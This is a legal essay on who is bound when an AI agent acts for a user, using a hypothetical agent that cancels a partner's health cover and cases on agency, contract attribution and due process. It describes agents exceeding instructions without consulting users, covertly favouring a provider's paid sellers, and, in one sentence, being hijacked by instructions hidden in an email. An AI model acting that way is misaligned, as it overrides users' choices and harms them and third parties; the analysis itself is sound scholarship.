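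Rida describes a possible remedy in the EU's revised digital identity rules. A digital wallet can carry an attestation that a merchant checks online, for instance that X may spend up to €100 on behalf of Y. If Dana's wallet had authorised her agent only to pay bills, an insurer that checked it could not reasonably have believed that the agent had power to cancel a policy. The agent would have had neither actual nor apparent authority to cancel, so she would have a good case for undoing the cancellation. EU countries were still introducing the wallets when Rida wrote in December 2025.

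A principal ratifies an unauthorised act by accepting it afterwards, and the act then binds the principal as if it had been authorised from the start. The principal can accept through conduct, such as keeping the benefits, but must know the material facts and accept the act as a whole. If Dana reads a confirmation that mentions Lee's removal and pays the lower premium for three months without objecting, the insurer can argue that she ratified the change. If the confirmation mentioned only the new price, she did not know the most important fact, Lee's removal. She also cannot keep the savings while rejecting his loss of cover.

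### How contract statutes treat software

US contract statutes reach a similar result without treating software as a representative. Every state except New York, along with the District of Columbia, has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model statute, according to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. Under Section 14, the parties' "electronic agents" can form a contract between them "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" what the software did or the terms it agreed, according to the Massachusetts Legislature's *Section 14*. Dana's enrolment in the cheaper plan, which her agent requested and the insurer's agent processed, fits this description closely.

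The statute's drafters regarded an electronic agent as a tool, and reasoned that whoever uses a tool is generally responsible for the results. Contract law normally requires an intention to make a contract, and the drafters found that intention in how people program and use the machine. They had in mind software that follows preset rules, such as a carmaker's computer that orders parts when stocks run low. They foresaw that programs might one day act autonomously, and left it to the courts to adapt the definition if that happened. Under Section 14, therefore, the lack of human review does not invalidate Dana's new contract, but the section does not settle whether her instruction covered it.

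The same statute protects people less when their software makes a mistake than when they make one themselves. Suppose Dana had clicked on the wrong plan on the insurer's automated website, and the site had given her no chance to correct the error. She could get out of the contract if she promptly told the insurer, followed reasonable instructions for returning anything she had received, and had not benefited from the new plan. This rule covers only errors an individual makes while dealing with someone else's electronic agent. If her own agent chooses the wrong plan, she has to rely on the ordinary law of mistake, which is harder to use when the other side had no reason to suspect an error.

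The UN trade law commission's Model Law on Automated Contracting (UNCITRAL, 2025) is a newer template. Under Article 7, the parties can agree on how to attribute an automated system's actions. If they have not, an action is attributed to the person who uses the system for that purpose. The accompanying guide for countries enacting the law explains that this is the person with the strongest link to the action. Relevant factors include who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited. The user need not have known about the individual steps, and an unexpected result does not by itself prevent attribution. Most of these factors point to Dana, although the provider controls many of the settings.

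Article 8, which countries can leave out, makes an exception when the user could not reasonably have expected an action and the counterparty knew, or should have known, that the user did not expect it. The counterparty then may not rely on the action. Dana could argue that nobody expects to lose family health cover after asking for lower bills, but the second condition would be harder for her to meet. Customers drop dependants for many ordinary reasons, such as a partner's new job, and nothing in the request showed that this one was a mistake. The case would be different if the insurer had seen many similar errors and knew that an AI agent had sent the request.

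The parties to a contract can also agree on other rules for unexpected actions. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) provides standard clauses drafted for the European Law Institute, but only for contracts between businesses, so Dana would probably have to accept the insurer's own terms. The Commonwealth's 2025 Model Law on Digital Trade also covers automated contracting, according to the Cambridge International Law Journal.

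UNCITRAL avoided the word "decision" in the article that gives legal recognition to automated actions because it did not want to imply that software has a will of its own. It did so even though one of its examples is software that rejects an insurance claim. In its account, the software generates the outcome of a process that a decision maker has put in place. Applied to Dana, this supports the view that she made the decision and the agent produced the result.

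But the model law gives way to consumer protection law and to rules on the automated processing of personal data. It also leaves users free to bring claims against the company that supplied the system. The cancellation can therefore be Dana's act under contract law and, at the same time, an automated decision about Lee under data protection law. Attributing the act under contract law determines whom the insurer can hold to the change, but it does not determine whether anyone owes Lee an explanation.

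This weakens the argument about Dana as well. A client who gives an investment manager discretion over a portfolio is bound by the manager's trades, but the manager still owes the client duties of care and loyalty when choosing those trades. So the law can treat an act as the client's own for one purpose and as the manager's judgment about the client's affairs for another.

### Choices the user never considered

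The claim that Dana acted through her agent would be most convincing if she had chosen the act herself, but she chose only a goal, which could be reached in many ways. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) discusses a more extreme instruction, to make $1 million on a retail web platform in a few months from an investment of $100,000. The agent has to choose the platform, goods, customers and marketing, and the user may have no view on any of them.

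Human representatives get vague instructions too. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of US agency law, requires a representative to interpret instructions reasonably to infer what the principal wants, and in some circumstances to ask. A human assistant usually knows, without being told, that a family's health insurance is a different kind of expense from a streaming subscription. An AI agent may also know this, in the sense that it would answer correctly if asked, but still not apply it when searching for savings.

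Kolt connects this to a familiar problem in computer science. When people give a system an objective, they often omit something they care about, and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, has observed that the system may then push the omitted thing to an extreme. Dana's monthly spending is easy to measure, but Lee's cover was not part of the stated goal, so an agent that looked only at spending would give no weight to Lee losing that cover.

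#### Was the cancellation within Dana's instruction?

One can reasonably argue that it was. The premium was a household cost, probably one of the largest, and Dana had given the agent access to the insurance account and excluded nothing. Authority normally extends to acts necessary or incidental to the principal's objective, and a cheaper health plan reduces monthly payments. If she had also turned off approval requests, the provider could say that she had chosen not to hear about individual savings.

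The argument against is stronger. Anyone who read the policy would have seen that it covered Lee and that cancelling it would do more than save money. Losing health cover can be ruinous, and in the United States people can often buy a new plan only at certain times of year. Dana could have answered a question about it in a few seconds. The new plan also left her paying a larger share of her medical bills, so household costs might not have fallen at all. A human assistant who cancelled the plan without asking would have misread the instruction, and there is no good reason to read it more broadly because software received it.

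On this analysis, Dana's agent had no actual authority to cancel, but the insurer can still argue that her login gave the agent apparent authority, or that she ratified the change by leaving it in place. If either argument succeeds, the cancellation binds Dana even though she neither chose nor authorised it. It is then hard to say that she decided to cancel, because the law holds her to the act to protect the insurer.

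#### Software that cannot owe anything

Kolt notes that under the Restatement, a representative must be a person or an organisation that can have rights and obligations, which rules out an AI agent. A human representative also agrees to act for the principal and under the principal's control, which software does not do. Strictly speaking, then, Dana has no representative, and courts would apply agency law to her by analogy.

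The analogy omits the duties that protect principals. A human representative who exceeds their authority can be liable for the excess, such as the extra $50 for the courier. Representatives also implicitly guarantee to counterparties that they have authority, and counterparties can sue them for losses caused by a lack of it. These liabilities give human representatives a reason to stay within their instructions. If courts attribute an AI agent's acts to its user but hold nobody liable as the representative, the user bears a principal's burdens without the usual protection.

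Treating the agent as a tool rather than a representative may be worse for the user. A representative can exceed its authority, which gives the principal a defence, but a tool has no authority to exceed, so its user cannot rely on that defence. The literature uses both descriptions. In *Towards Agentic AI Governance*, Raji and Bashir (2026) reviewed 21 peer-reviewed papers and found that some discuss such systems as tools that pursue goals autonomously, and others as agents of a particular principal.

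Businesses have also found it hard to blame their software. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements about fares. A user who accepts that result has to explain why a consumer should be able to disown an agent when an airline cannot. The best explanation is that the airline chose, configured and profited from its chatbot and could test it before customers used it, while Dana chose her agent but could do little to test it.

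### Lawyers who make mistakes and lawyers who disappear

Lawyers are the closest human precedent for an AI agent whose errors can cause its user a serious loss. They have wide discretion in matters their clients often do not understand, and courts usually hold clients to what their lawyers do.

In *Link v. Wabash Railroad* (1962), Link had sued a railroad after his car collided with a train. Six years into the case, his lawyer missed a pretrial conference because he was preparing papers for another court, and the judge dismissed the suit the same day. The US Supreme Court upheld the dismissal by four votes to three. The majority reasoned that Link had freely chosen his lawyer and could not avoid the consequences of what the lawyer did or failed to do. Letting the case continue to spare Link would make the railroad suffer for a mistake on his side, and he could sue the lawyer for malpractice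 instead. Justice Black, dissenting, thought it unfair to punish a client who had done nothing wrong and may have known nothing of his lawyer's conduct.

Much of the majority's reasoning applies to Dana. She chose her agent, and the insurer did nothing to cause the agent's mistake. But the court answered the concern about unfairness by pointing to the client's malpractice claim, and lawyers are licensed professionals who owe their clients a recognised standard of care. It is much less certain that a user has a comparable claim against the provider. Without one, the rule in *Link* would leave the user with the whole loss.

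Under *Maples v. Thomas* (2012), a client is still bound by a lawyer's ordinary negligence, but a lawyer who has abandoned the client no longer acts as the client's representative. Two lawyers at a New York firm represented Cory Maples, a prisoner on death row in Alabama, and both left the firm without telling him or the court. When an Alabama court rejected his petition, its clerk mailed the order to them, and the firm's mailroom returned the envelopes unopened. A local lawyer formally on the case did nothing. Maples missed the deadline to appeal, which would normally have barred him from raising his claims in federal court. The Supreme Court excused the failure by seven votes to two because his lawyers had abandoned him.

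Something like abandonment can happen with AI agents. A provider might suspend an account while the user believes the agent is still watching for an insurance renewal. An attacker might take control of the agent through instructions hidden in an email, so that it pursues the attacker's goal. In both cases the user has good reason to say that nobody was acting for them. Dana's agent was still pursuing her goal, though badly, so her case is closer to Link than to Maples.

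Legal practice also has a safeguard that applies before anything goes wrong. A lawyer can make many tactical choices alone, but being hired does not normally authorise the lawyer to settle the case without the client's agreement. A similar rule for AI agents would let Dana's agent compare plans, gather documents and draft a cancellation, but would require her specific consent before it gave up her health cover. This would protect her without anyone having to decide whether the agent had made a "decision" about her.

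### Guardians and representative payees

Some people who act for another person are supervised as though they were making decisions about that person. For example, a court may appoint a guardian for an adult who can no longer make some or all of their own decisions. In the United States, guardians typically have to report to the court every year and may need its permission for major steps, such as selling the person's home. Busy courts do not always read the reports closely. The person under guardianship can ask the court to restore their rights or replace the guardian.

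The US Social Security Administration uses a similar arrangement for benefits. If it concludes that someone cannot manage their payments, it appoints a representative payee to receive the money. It ordinarily notifies the beneficiary beforehand, and the beneficiary can appeal both the appointment and the choice of payee. Payees must spend the money on the beneficiary's needs, save what is left, and keep records. Many must also submit a yearly account.

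This supervision plausibly exists because the person represented cannot provide it. A person with advanced dementia cannot check a guardian's spending or dismiss the guardian, so a court does some of the checking, whereas a client can ask a lawyer what is happening and hire someone else. If that is the whole explanation, the case for procedural rights against an AI agent depends on how well users can monitor and dismiss it.

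But the explanation does not fit durable powers of attorney, which let people appoint, while still capable, a representative whose authority continues after they lose capacity. The person can then neither monitor nor dismiss the representative, yet no court routinely supervises the representative. The difference seems to be that the person chose the representative in advance, while a court or agency chooses a guardian or payee. The Social Security Administration applies this distinction strictly. It does not accept a power of attorney as authority to manage someone's benefits, so the holder has to apply to become a payee.

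Supervision thus seems to depend on both whether the person can control the representative and whether someone else imposed it. Most users of AI agents meet neither condition fully. Dana chose her agent and could switch it off in a minute. But she had difficulty monitoring it, because she had no occasion to stop it before it acted, and stopping it afterwards could not restore Lee's cover. Kolt argues that users often lack information when choosing an agent and when trying to judge its work. Checking everything the agent does would solve the problem but remove most of the benefit of having one.

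Some users are in a weaker position than Dana. An adult child might set up an agent for a parent with dementia, or a care home might set one up for its residents. The person whose money the agent spends would not have chosen it and could not control it, so the reasons for supervising guardians would apply in full, even though the representative was software.

For ordinary users, the rules on powers of attorney are a better model. Under the Uniform Power of Attorney Act, which most US states have enacted, a representative can take certain risky actions, such as making gifts or changing who receives a life insurance payout, only if the document expressly authorises them. A spouse or certain other relatives can also ask a court to review the representative's conduct. This review exists to protect the person who granted the power, so a similar rule would help Lee only where Dana's interests and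 Lee's coincided.

### Loyalty in place of procedure

The duty of loyalty applies when the agent makes a choice, including choices the user never sees, whereas the right to an explanation or a review helps users who already know that something has gone wrong. Kolt argues that AI agents raise the problems that made the duty necessary for human representatives. They have information that users lack, exercise discretion under vague instructions, and may act in someone else's interests.

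Under the Restatement, loyalty forbids a representative to:

- take material benefits from transactions made for the principal;
- act for the other side in such a transaction;
- compete with the principal or help the principal's competitors;
- use the principal's property or confidential information for anyone else's purposes.

Riedl and Desai show why a user might need this protection even when an agent appears to have done its job. A user asks for an item for less than $500. The agent finds one for $425 and another for $450, and buys the more expensive one because the agent's provider has a deal with that seller. The user gets the item within the stated limit and may never learn of the cheaper offer. A human representative who did this would break the duty of loyalty. A right of appeal would not help, because the user has no reason to appeal.

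Such a preference could come from instructions the provider gives the model and the user does not see. The version of OpenAI's Model Spec that Riedl and Desai examined, from February 2025, ranked instructions from the platform and the developer above the user's. That order has legitimate uses, such as stopping users from misusing a service, but it also means a provider could favour certain sellers without changing anything the user asked for. Training can have a similar effect. In another of their examples, an agent pays more for a phonograph because the seller has committed to ending animal cruelty. Nobody profits, but the agent has spent the user's money on values the user did not choose.

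#### Who would owe the duty

Proposals for AI agents impose the duty of loyalty on providers or build it into the product. In the proposals Kolt collects, some researchers want a general principle that agents put users' interests ahead of other parties'. Others prefer specific rules, such as requiring agents to reveal conflicts of interest and banning them from disclosing information against the user's interests. Kolt also suggests presuming that an agent is disloyal unless it can explain how its actions served the user, an idea adapted from work by the privacy scholars Neil Richards and Woodrow Hartzog. Riedl and Desai argue that developers should train agents to be loyal to users except where that would break the law.

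Jack Balkin, a law professor at Yale, made a similar proposal for online platforms, arguing that companies holding people's personal data should owe them fiduciary duties, as doctors and lawyers do. Lina Khan and David Pozen objected in 2019 that company directors already owe duties to shareholders, whose interests often conflict with those of users when the company depends on advertising. Balkin answered that companies may pursue profit only within the law, so a legal duty to users would take precedence. He is right about which duty comes first in law, but a provider that earns fees from sellers still has a constant incentive to interpret its duty to buyers narrowly.

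The history of ad blockers suggests what may happen without such a duty. Gamba, Romero and Schoenebeck (2026), in *Agentic AI*, recount how Eyeo, the company behind Adblock Plus, began letting "acceptable" ads through by default in 2011 and charged larger advertisers for inclusion. German courts upheld the practice. The software still blocked many ads, but Eyeo now earned money from the businesses whose ads people had installed it to avoid. Meta plans to charge sellers when Muse completes a purchase, which would put it in a similar position.

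Gamba and colleagues also argue that technical standards and default settings can determine whose interests an agent serves before any individual user has a complaint. An industry foundation now governs the Model Context Protocol, a widely used standard for connecting agents to outside tools. Platform companies sit on the foundation's governing board, while user organisations have no formal standing. A duty that users enforce through individual lawsuits would be hard to apply to decisions about such standards.

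#### What loyalty would have done for Dana

A duty of loyalty might have done little for Dana. If the new plan's seller paid the provider a commission, she would have a strong complaint. Without a payment or some other conflict of interest, the agent was working for her benefit but misjudged what she wanted. A loyal provider could still sell an agent that cancels the wrong policy. Agency law deals with such errors mainly through other duties, which require representatives to be careful, stay within their authority and keep the principal informed.

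The duty to keep the principal informed comes closest to what Dana needed. Agency law already provides for this kind of notice by requiring a representative to use reasonable effort to pass on facts that the principal would want to know. A human assistant would have had to mention Lee. Kolt points out that this duty is hard to apply to AI because researchers cannot reliably establish what a model knows. That difficulty may be smaller than it sounds in Dana's case. The agent opened a document that named the people covered, and a provider could require its agents to report such facts before ending any policy, whatever the model knew.

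### Loyalty to the user and harm to others

A loyal agent can be bad for everyone except its user. Riedl and Desai describe bots that book restaurant tables so that someone can resell them. The bots serve the reseller, but diners pay more and the restaurant loses money on tables nobody claims. Similarly, an agent negotiating a sale may serve its user best by keeping silent about a defect. Lee faces the same problem, since an agent devoted to Dana's interests might have good reason to drop Lee's cover if Dana were healthy and didn't care whether Lee was covered.

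One reply is that an agent can have no more power than its user, and sometimes the user has no right to do what the agent did. In California, for example, spouses may not cancel health insurance that covers the other while their divorce is pending, unless the other consents in writing or a court allows it. An agent that cancelled the policy without either would put its user in breach of a court order, however loyal it was. This limit protects third parties only where they already have a right against the user. Outside divorce, a policyholder can often remove an adult partner from a plan without asking them.

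As a further limit, Riedl and Desai want developers to treat disclosure as part of honesty, so that an agent reveals that it is an AI and whom it represents. A restaurant could then accept bookings from its regular customers' agents and refuse those from resellers. Agency law already encourages human representatives to disclose that they act for someone else, because a representative who hides the principal's existence can become personally liable on the contract. Disclosure would have given Matt Robb's buyer a reason to ask whether Robb knew about the pickup. It would not have helped Lee, who had no dealings with Dana's agent and so would have received no disclosure.

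One could also reply that a loyal agent would have protected Lee, because Dana cares what happens to her partner. An agent that considered only her finances would serve her badly. This argument is persuasive for couples who get on well, and it gives another reason to think the cancellation fell outside her instruction. But it makes Lee's protection depend on Dana's affection, so it fails when partners are separating and does not protect strangers.

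Kolt pairs loyalty with a principle of inclusivity, which takes account of the harm agents' actions can do to people other than users and to society at large. That seems better than relying on loyalty alone, since human professionals already combine loyalty to clients with duties to others. A lawyer, for example, must advocate for a client but may not lie to the court. Under agency law, representatives owe duties mainly to their principals, with some protection for counterparties such as the insurer. Lee is neither a principal nor a counterparty, so any claim Lee has must rest on what Dana owes a partner, what the insurer owes the people it covers, or a separate duty the provider owes to people its agents affect.

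## What due process requires and whether it reaches private agents

If a state agency had ended Lee's health cover, Lee would have had a claim that did not depend on Dana or a contract. The Fourteenth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids states to take a person's life, liberty or property without due process of law, and the Fifth Amendment restricts the federal government in the same way. The Supreme Court explained what this means for public benefits in two cases from the 1970s, which lower courts have since applied to government software. Dana's provider and insurer are private companies, which the Constitution generally does not bind, but people who want fair procedures from private companies often start from these cases.

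### A hearing before the money stops

In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the U.S. Supreme Court heard a case about 20 New York City residents who had lost their welfare payments or were about to lose them. Under the city's procedure, a caseworker who doubted a recipient's eligibility first discussed those doubts with the recipient. If a supervisor agreed that the recipient was ineligible, the city sent a letter with its reasons. The recipient then had seven days to ask a higher official to review the file, and could support the request with a written statement. If the official upheld the finding, payments stopped at once. The recipient could appear at a hearing and question witnesses only after that.

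The court first held that people who qualify for welfare have a legal entitlement to it, so the government must follow due process before taking it away. How much process it owes depends on how serious the loss would be and how strong the government's interest is in acting quickly. Welfare pays for food, housing and medical care. Someone who loses it by mistake may have nothing to live on while waiting for a hearing, and has to look for food when they should be preparing a case. The court concluded that the hearing had to come before the payments stopped, and that the recipient must have:

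- timely notice that gives detailed reasons;
- a chance to present evidence and arguments in person and to question opposing witnesses;
- a lawyer, if the recipient can find one;
- an impartial decision-maker who took no part in the decision under review;
- a decision based only on the rules and the evidence at the hearing, with a statement of reasons.

The city already let recipients write to the reviewing official, but the court thought this was unrealistic for people with little education and no professional help. It also thought the caseworker could not speak for them, because the caseworker had usually gathered the evidence against them.

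Justice Black dissented, objecting that the government would have to keep paying people it believed were ineligible, some of them dishonest, and could rarely recover the money. He also predicted that officials would take longer to approve new applicants if removing them later became harder.

### The three factors of Mathews v. Eldridge

Six years later, the court declined to require the same hearing for disability insurance. George Eldridge had received disability benefits since 1968 for chronic anxiety and back strain. In 1972 a state agency sent him a questionnaire and obtained reports from his doctor and a psychiatric consultant. The agency then told him in writing that it believed his disability had ended, explained why, and invited him to send more evidence. Eldridge disputed part of the medical description and replied that the agency already had enough evidence. His benefits ended that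 summer, and he could have a full hearing only after they stopped.

The opinion in *Mathews v. Eldridge*, which the Social Security Administration's *SSR 76-23c* (1976) reprints, sets out three factors for deciding how much procedure the government owes:

1. the private interest that the official action will affect;
2. the risk that the existing procedure will take that interest away by mistake, and the probable value of additional safeguards;
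3. the government's interest, including the cost and administrative burden of those safeguards.

On the first factor, the court noted that disability insurance does not depend on financial need, so a person who loses it is less likely than a welfare recipient to become destitute, though it accepted that the hardship could still be significant because a final decision took more than a year. On the second, it considered mistakes less likely because disability decisions usually rest on doctors' reports, and Eldridge could see the evidence and answer it in writing. On the third, it expected that most people would demand a hearing if their benefits continued until it took place, and the extra spending might leave less money for others who deserved help. Six justices found the existing procedure sufficient. Justice Brennan, one of two who dissented, pointed out that after the benefits stopped,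 Eldridge's family lost their home to foreclosure and their furniture to repossession, and had to sleep in one bed.

The two sides also disagreed about how often the agency was wrong. By one measure, 58.6 percent of appealed reconsideration decisions were reversed; by another, the overall reversal rate was 3.3 percent. The higher figure covers only people who persisted with an appeal, who may have had unusually strong cases, while the lower one can miss people who lost benefits by mistake and never appealed. The court gave such statistics limited weight, partly because people could submit new evidence on appeal, so a reversal did not prove that the first decision was wrong when officials made it. Error rates for AI agents have the same problem if they count only the mistakes that users report.

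#### A worked example

Courts do not usually put numbers on the three factors, but illustrative figures show how the reasoning works. Suppose a provider is deciding whether its agent should ask for confirmation before cancelling an insurance policy. Asking costs $2 per cancellation, including the user's time, and reduces the share of wrongful cancellations from 2 percent to 0.5 percent. Each wrongful cancellation costs the people affected $3,000.

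The expected saving is the reduction in the error rate multiplied by the loss from each error:

(0.02 − 0.005) × $3,000 = $45 per cancellation

The step costs $2 per cancellation and has a net benefit of $43 per cancellation. Over 10,000 cancellations, it would cost $20,000, prevent 150 wrongful cancellations, and avoid $450,000 in losses.

With the same error rates, the step stops being worthwhile when a mistake costs less than about $133, since 1.5 percent of $133 is roughly $2. Asking is therefore easy to justify before cancelling health insurance, but not before cancelling a $10 music subscription. At $3,000 per mistake, the step pays for itself even if it prevents only one wrongful cancellation for every 1,500 times the agent asks.

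The second factor concerns the value of *additional* safeguards, so each one has to justify its own cost. Suppose the provider also considers having an employee check every cancellation, at $10 each, which would reduce errors from 0.5 percent to 0.3 percent. The check would save only $6 per cancellation, so it would not be required under this calculation, even though it would prevent some serious harm.

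In *Mathews* the government paid for the safeguards and also had an interest in not paying ineligible people. With a private agent, the provider pays to build the confirmation step, while most of the savings go to Dana and Lee. A provider that considers only its own costs may therefore leave out a step that is worth far more than $2 to the people affected.

#### What the numbers leave out

In *Goldberg*, the court cited a basic national commitment to the dignity and well-being of everyone in the country as a reason for the hearing. The three *Mathews* factors have no obvious place for dignity. The legal scholar Jerry Mashaw made this criticism soon after *Mathews*, arguing that the court had focused on accuracy and cost and neglected other reasons for a fair process.

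The Supreme Court has not treated accuracy as the only purpose of due process. In *Carey v. Piphus* (1978), it held that students suspended without a proper hearing could recover nominal damages of up to one dollar even if their suspensions were justified. The opinion describes one aim of due process as giving people a feeling that the government has dealt with them fairly. The $45 in the insurance example does not include this value, since a person might want to be asked about losing health cover even if the agent was certain to make the right choice.

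Averages also don't show who suffers the remaining errors. The confirmation step would still leave 50 wrongful cancellations in 10,000, and a $3,000 loss that one household can afford could leave another without treatment. The calculated result would be the same even if most of those 50 people were partners or children whom the agent never contacts, though a confirmation request to Dana gives Lee no chance to be heard.

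Still, being heard has less value in minor matters. Few people would feel disrespected if an agent renewed their parking permit without consulting them, and users who get frequent requests learn to approve them without reading. The argument from dignity supports asking people about decisions they would regard as theirs to make, not about every decision.

### What courts did with automated government decisions

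Lower courts have applied these principles to several software programs that cut benefits or threatened jobs. None was an AI agent, and some did little more than compare lists. But the judges still had to decide what people need to know when software contributes to a decision, and whether an agency can blame the software or its data.

#### Food aid in Michigan

The Sixth Circuit's *Barry v. Lyon* (2016) describes a Michigan program that compared people receiving public assistance with a police list of outstanding felony warrants. When the program found a match, it automatically closed the person's food-aid file and generated a notice. Federal law disqualified people who were fleeing from justice, but Michigan cut off anyone with an outstanding felony warrant without checking whether they were fleeing.

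Walter Barry, a man with a mental disability who lived with his mother in Detroit, received $186 a month in food aid. In December 2012 he learned that he would lose it because of a "criminal justice disqualification". His mother took him to the police, who fingerprinted him and confirmed he had no criminal history with them. At a hearing in January 2013, a judge ordered the state to continue the aid because it could not show why it had disqualified him. In May his caseworker found a warrant still in the system and closed the case again. Barry's brother had given police Barry's name when they arrested the brother some 25 years earlier.

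The federal appeals court held that the notices violated due process. They did not identify which member of the household had caused the problem, which of five kinds of disqualification applied, what the charge was, or which police force had issued the warrant. Recipients could call the agency, but it had instructed its staff not to tell callers about their fugitive status. Without this information, people could not decide whether to contest the cut-off or what to prove at a hearing.

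The state argued that inaccurate police data caused the harm. The court rejected this because recipients were harmed only when the state used the data to take away their food aid. *Food Assistance Cut Off Without Due Process* (2023), by the ACLU of Michigan, which helped bring the case, reports that the affected class included about 20,000 people and that the state owed an estimated $60 million in past benefits.

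Barry won his first hearing, but it did not correct the warrant record, so the same error reappeared four months later. An agent that has stored false information, for example that a user's partner has other insurance, could likewise repeat a mistake after someone has reversed its first effect. A useful remedy has to correct the stored information as well as the outcome.

#### Teachers' scores in Houston

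Houston's school district rated many of its teachers with software from the company SAS, which estimated how much each teacher had improved students' test results. In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Texas considered whether the school district could use those scores to dismiss teachers. SAS treated its methods as trade secrets and did not disclose them to the teachers or the school district. The school district did not check the scores, and conceded that teachers could not reproduce their own.

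The teachers wanted to check whether SAS had calculated their scores correctly from the right data. That was difficult because each score depended on everyone else's. The district had told teachers that it would not correct one person's score after the analysis was complete, because that would mean paying for a new analysis of the whole district and might change other teachers' results. The judge thought this made the system fragile, since teachers could not rule out an error in their own scores without access to data on all the others.

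The district replied that the score was only one factor in a dismissal. The judge found this hard to believe because the district aimed to keep no more than 15 percent of the teachers it rated ineffective, and it defined effectiveness by these scores. He thought SAS could keep its trade secrets, but that the district could not then base dismissals on a secret calculation that denied teachers due process.

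The judge allowed the teachers' procedural claim to go to trial but rejected their other constitutional claims, including one that the scores bore no rational relation to good teaching. He held that a government may use a "blunt" tool that works only slightly. The parties then settled. According to the AFT's *Federal Suit Settlement*, a press release from the teachers' national union, the district agreed not to dismiss teachers over scores they could not independently test. Due process thus gave the teachers a strong argument for being able to check their scores, but not for a better method of measuring teaching.

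#### Home care in Arkansas

In January 2016 Arkansas began using an algorithm in place of nurses' judgment to set hours of home care for older and disabled people. The state cut the weekly hours of Ethel Jacobs, a 90-year-old with advanced dementia and a feeding tube, from 46 to 35. According to Legal Aid of Arkansas' *Federal Judge Orders DHS to Stop Benefit Cuts* (2016), a statement from her lawyers, 47 percent of participants in the programme lost hours. During a three-day trial, the algorithm's inventor, Brant Fries, found that the state's software had put Jacobs in a less severe category than it should have. A federal judge then ordered the state to restore her hours until it explained the specific reasons for the change in writing. The order covered only her, but the state promised to correct its notices for everyone.

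Other participants sued in a state court and won on a different ground. In *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2017), as summarised by Justia, the state's supreme court upheld a temporary order protecting them. They alleged that the algorithm had cut their hours by an average of 43 percent. In 2018 the trial court barred the state from using the method to allocate hours until it adopted the rule properly. By the department's own account, the court did so because the department's public notice had not explained the nature and significance of the new method. The court was enforcing rulemaking procedure, so its decision did not establish a constitutional right to an explanation for each person.

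The two Arkansas cases concern protections at different stages. Jacobs needed to know why her own hours had fallen, while the public needed a chance to object before the state changed the method for everyone. An AI agent can raise both concerns, because a provider that changes the agent's default settings may alter thousands of outcomes before any user has a decision to contest.

Landau, Dempsey and colleagues (2024), in *Challenging the Machine*, recommend that governments plan from the beginning for people to contest decisions. They distinguish several sources of error, such as wrong data about a person, software that misstates the law, and staff who misread a recommendation. They also recommend that agencies be able to reproduce a contested decision by getting the same result from the same inputs. This is harder with an agent that consults live websites, because the pages may have changed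 by the time of the appeal. The agency would need to keep a copy of what the agent retrieved, and a record of which version of the agent it used and each action the agent took.

### When a letter is not a decision

In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), an Australian court had to ask whether there had been a decision at all, whereas the courts in the American cases did not doubt that the government had acted. Pintarich owed tax and interest. The tax office sent him a computer-generated letter that appeared to accept about A$839,000 as full payment of both. He paid that sum, but the tax office later said he still owed interest. An officer had entered information into a template system and had not seen the finished letter before it went out.

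Two of the three judges found for the tax office. They held that a decision generally requires both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an outward expression of that conclusion. The letter was an outward expression, but no official had concluded that Pintarich should be excused from paying the interest, so in the majority's view the tax office had made no decision that he could hold it to.

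Justice Kerr dissented. He observed that automated systems were challenging the expectation that a human reaches a conclusion before an agency announces it, and that the law had to take account of this. He also thought it would undermine basic principles of administrative law if officials could send what looked like a decision and then disown it because of what they had or had not been thinking. The dissent is more convincing as a rule for automated government, because people who receive official letters can read the text but cannot know whether an official thought about it. The majority's concern has some force, since a template error should not necessarily bind the treasury to give up large sums, but a court could address that by asking whether the recipient reasonably relied on the letter.

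The majority's test in *Pintarich* differs sharply from the SCHUFA ruling, in which the Court of Justice of the EU treated the automatic calculation of a credit score as a decision. If the test applied to an unsupervised AI agent in a public agency, much of what the agent did might not count as a decision. People could then be unable to rely on favourable outcomes, as happened to Pintarich. The test could also help someone who faced an unfavourable outcome, because the agency would not have properly used an official power that requires a decision.

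Australian legislation already avoids the problem in some fields, such as social security, by treating a computer's output as the decision of a named official. A broader proposal came from the royal commission into Robodebt, an unlawful scheme that used averaged income data to demand money from welfare recipients. In 2023 the commission recommended that the government consider a consistent legal framework for automation. Under it, people would have a clear route to review, agencies would explain their automated processes in plain language, and independent experts could examine the rules in the software. The government began consulting on a framework in November 2024.

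### Agents in public administration

Due process requirements depend heavily on who uses the agent. A government agency may use its own agent to decide about people, rely on a contractor's agent, or receive a filing from an agent belonging to a member of the public.

#### An agency's own agent

If a welfare office's AI agent ends someone's benefits, the office has ended them. US law treats AI as property, as Mukherjee and Chang note in *Operational Agency* (2026), so the agent cannot take over the office's obligations. The recipient would have the same right to notice and a hearing as if an employee had made the decision.

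It is less clear whether a second agent could conduct the review. The U.S. Supreme Court required a reviewer who had not taken part in the original decision. Another copy of the same model would meet that requirement in a narrow sense, but it would have the same training and might make the same mistake. A person who read only the agent's summary would not be much better, since the summary might omit the fact that mattered. The reviewer would need to see the underlying evidence, as the hearing officer in *Goldberg* would have.

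In April 2025 the White House Office of Management and Budget set minimum practices for federal agencies' use of "high-impact" AI in a memorandum, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*. This includes AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions or actions with legal or similarly significant effects on people. Agencies must test these systems before using them, assess their impact, monitor them, and provide human oversight. Where appropriate, people who are negatively affected should have access to timely human review and a chance to appeal. The memorandum gave agencies a year to comply and allowed them to waive the practices in some circumstances.

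The definition includes actions, so it can cover an agent that closes a file as well as a program that recommends closing it. But a memorandum to agencies does not give individuals a right to sue, and it does not directly govern the states, which run programmes such as food aid and Medicaid. Landau and colleagues had recommended that federal officials use their authority over such programmes to require states to make automated decisions contestable.

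#### A contractor's agent

The Houston case suggests that an agency must still provide due process when it buys its software from a contractor. If the contractor will not disclose enough for people to challenge a result, the agency may have to stop using the product for serious decisions. Landau and colleagues would address this before purchase, with contracts that make contestability a core feature and prevent suppliers from using trade secrets to obstruct challenges.

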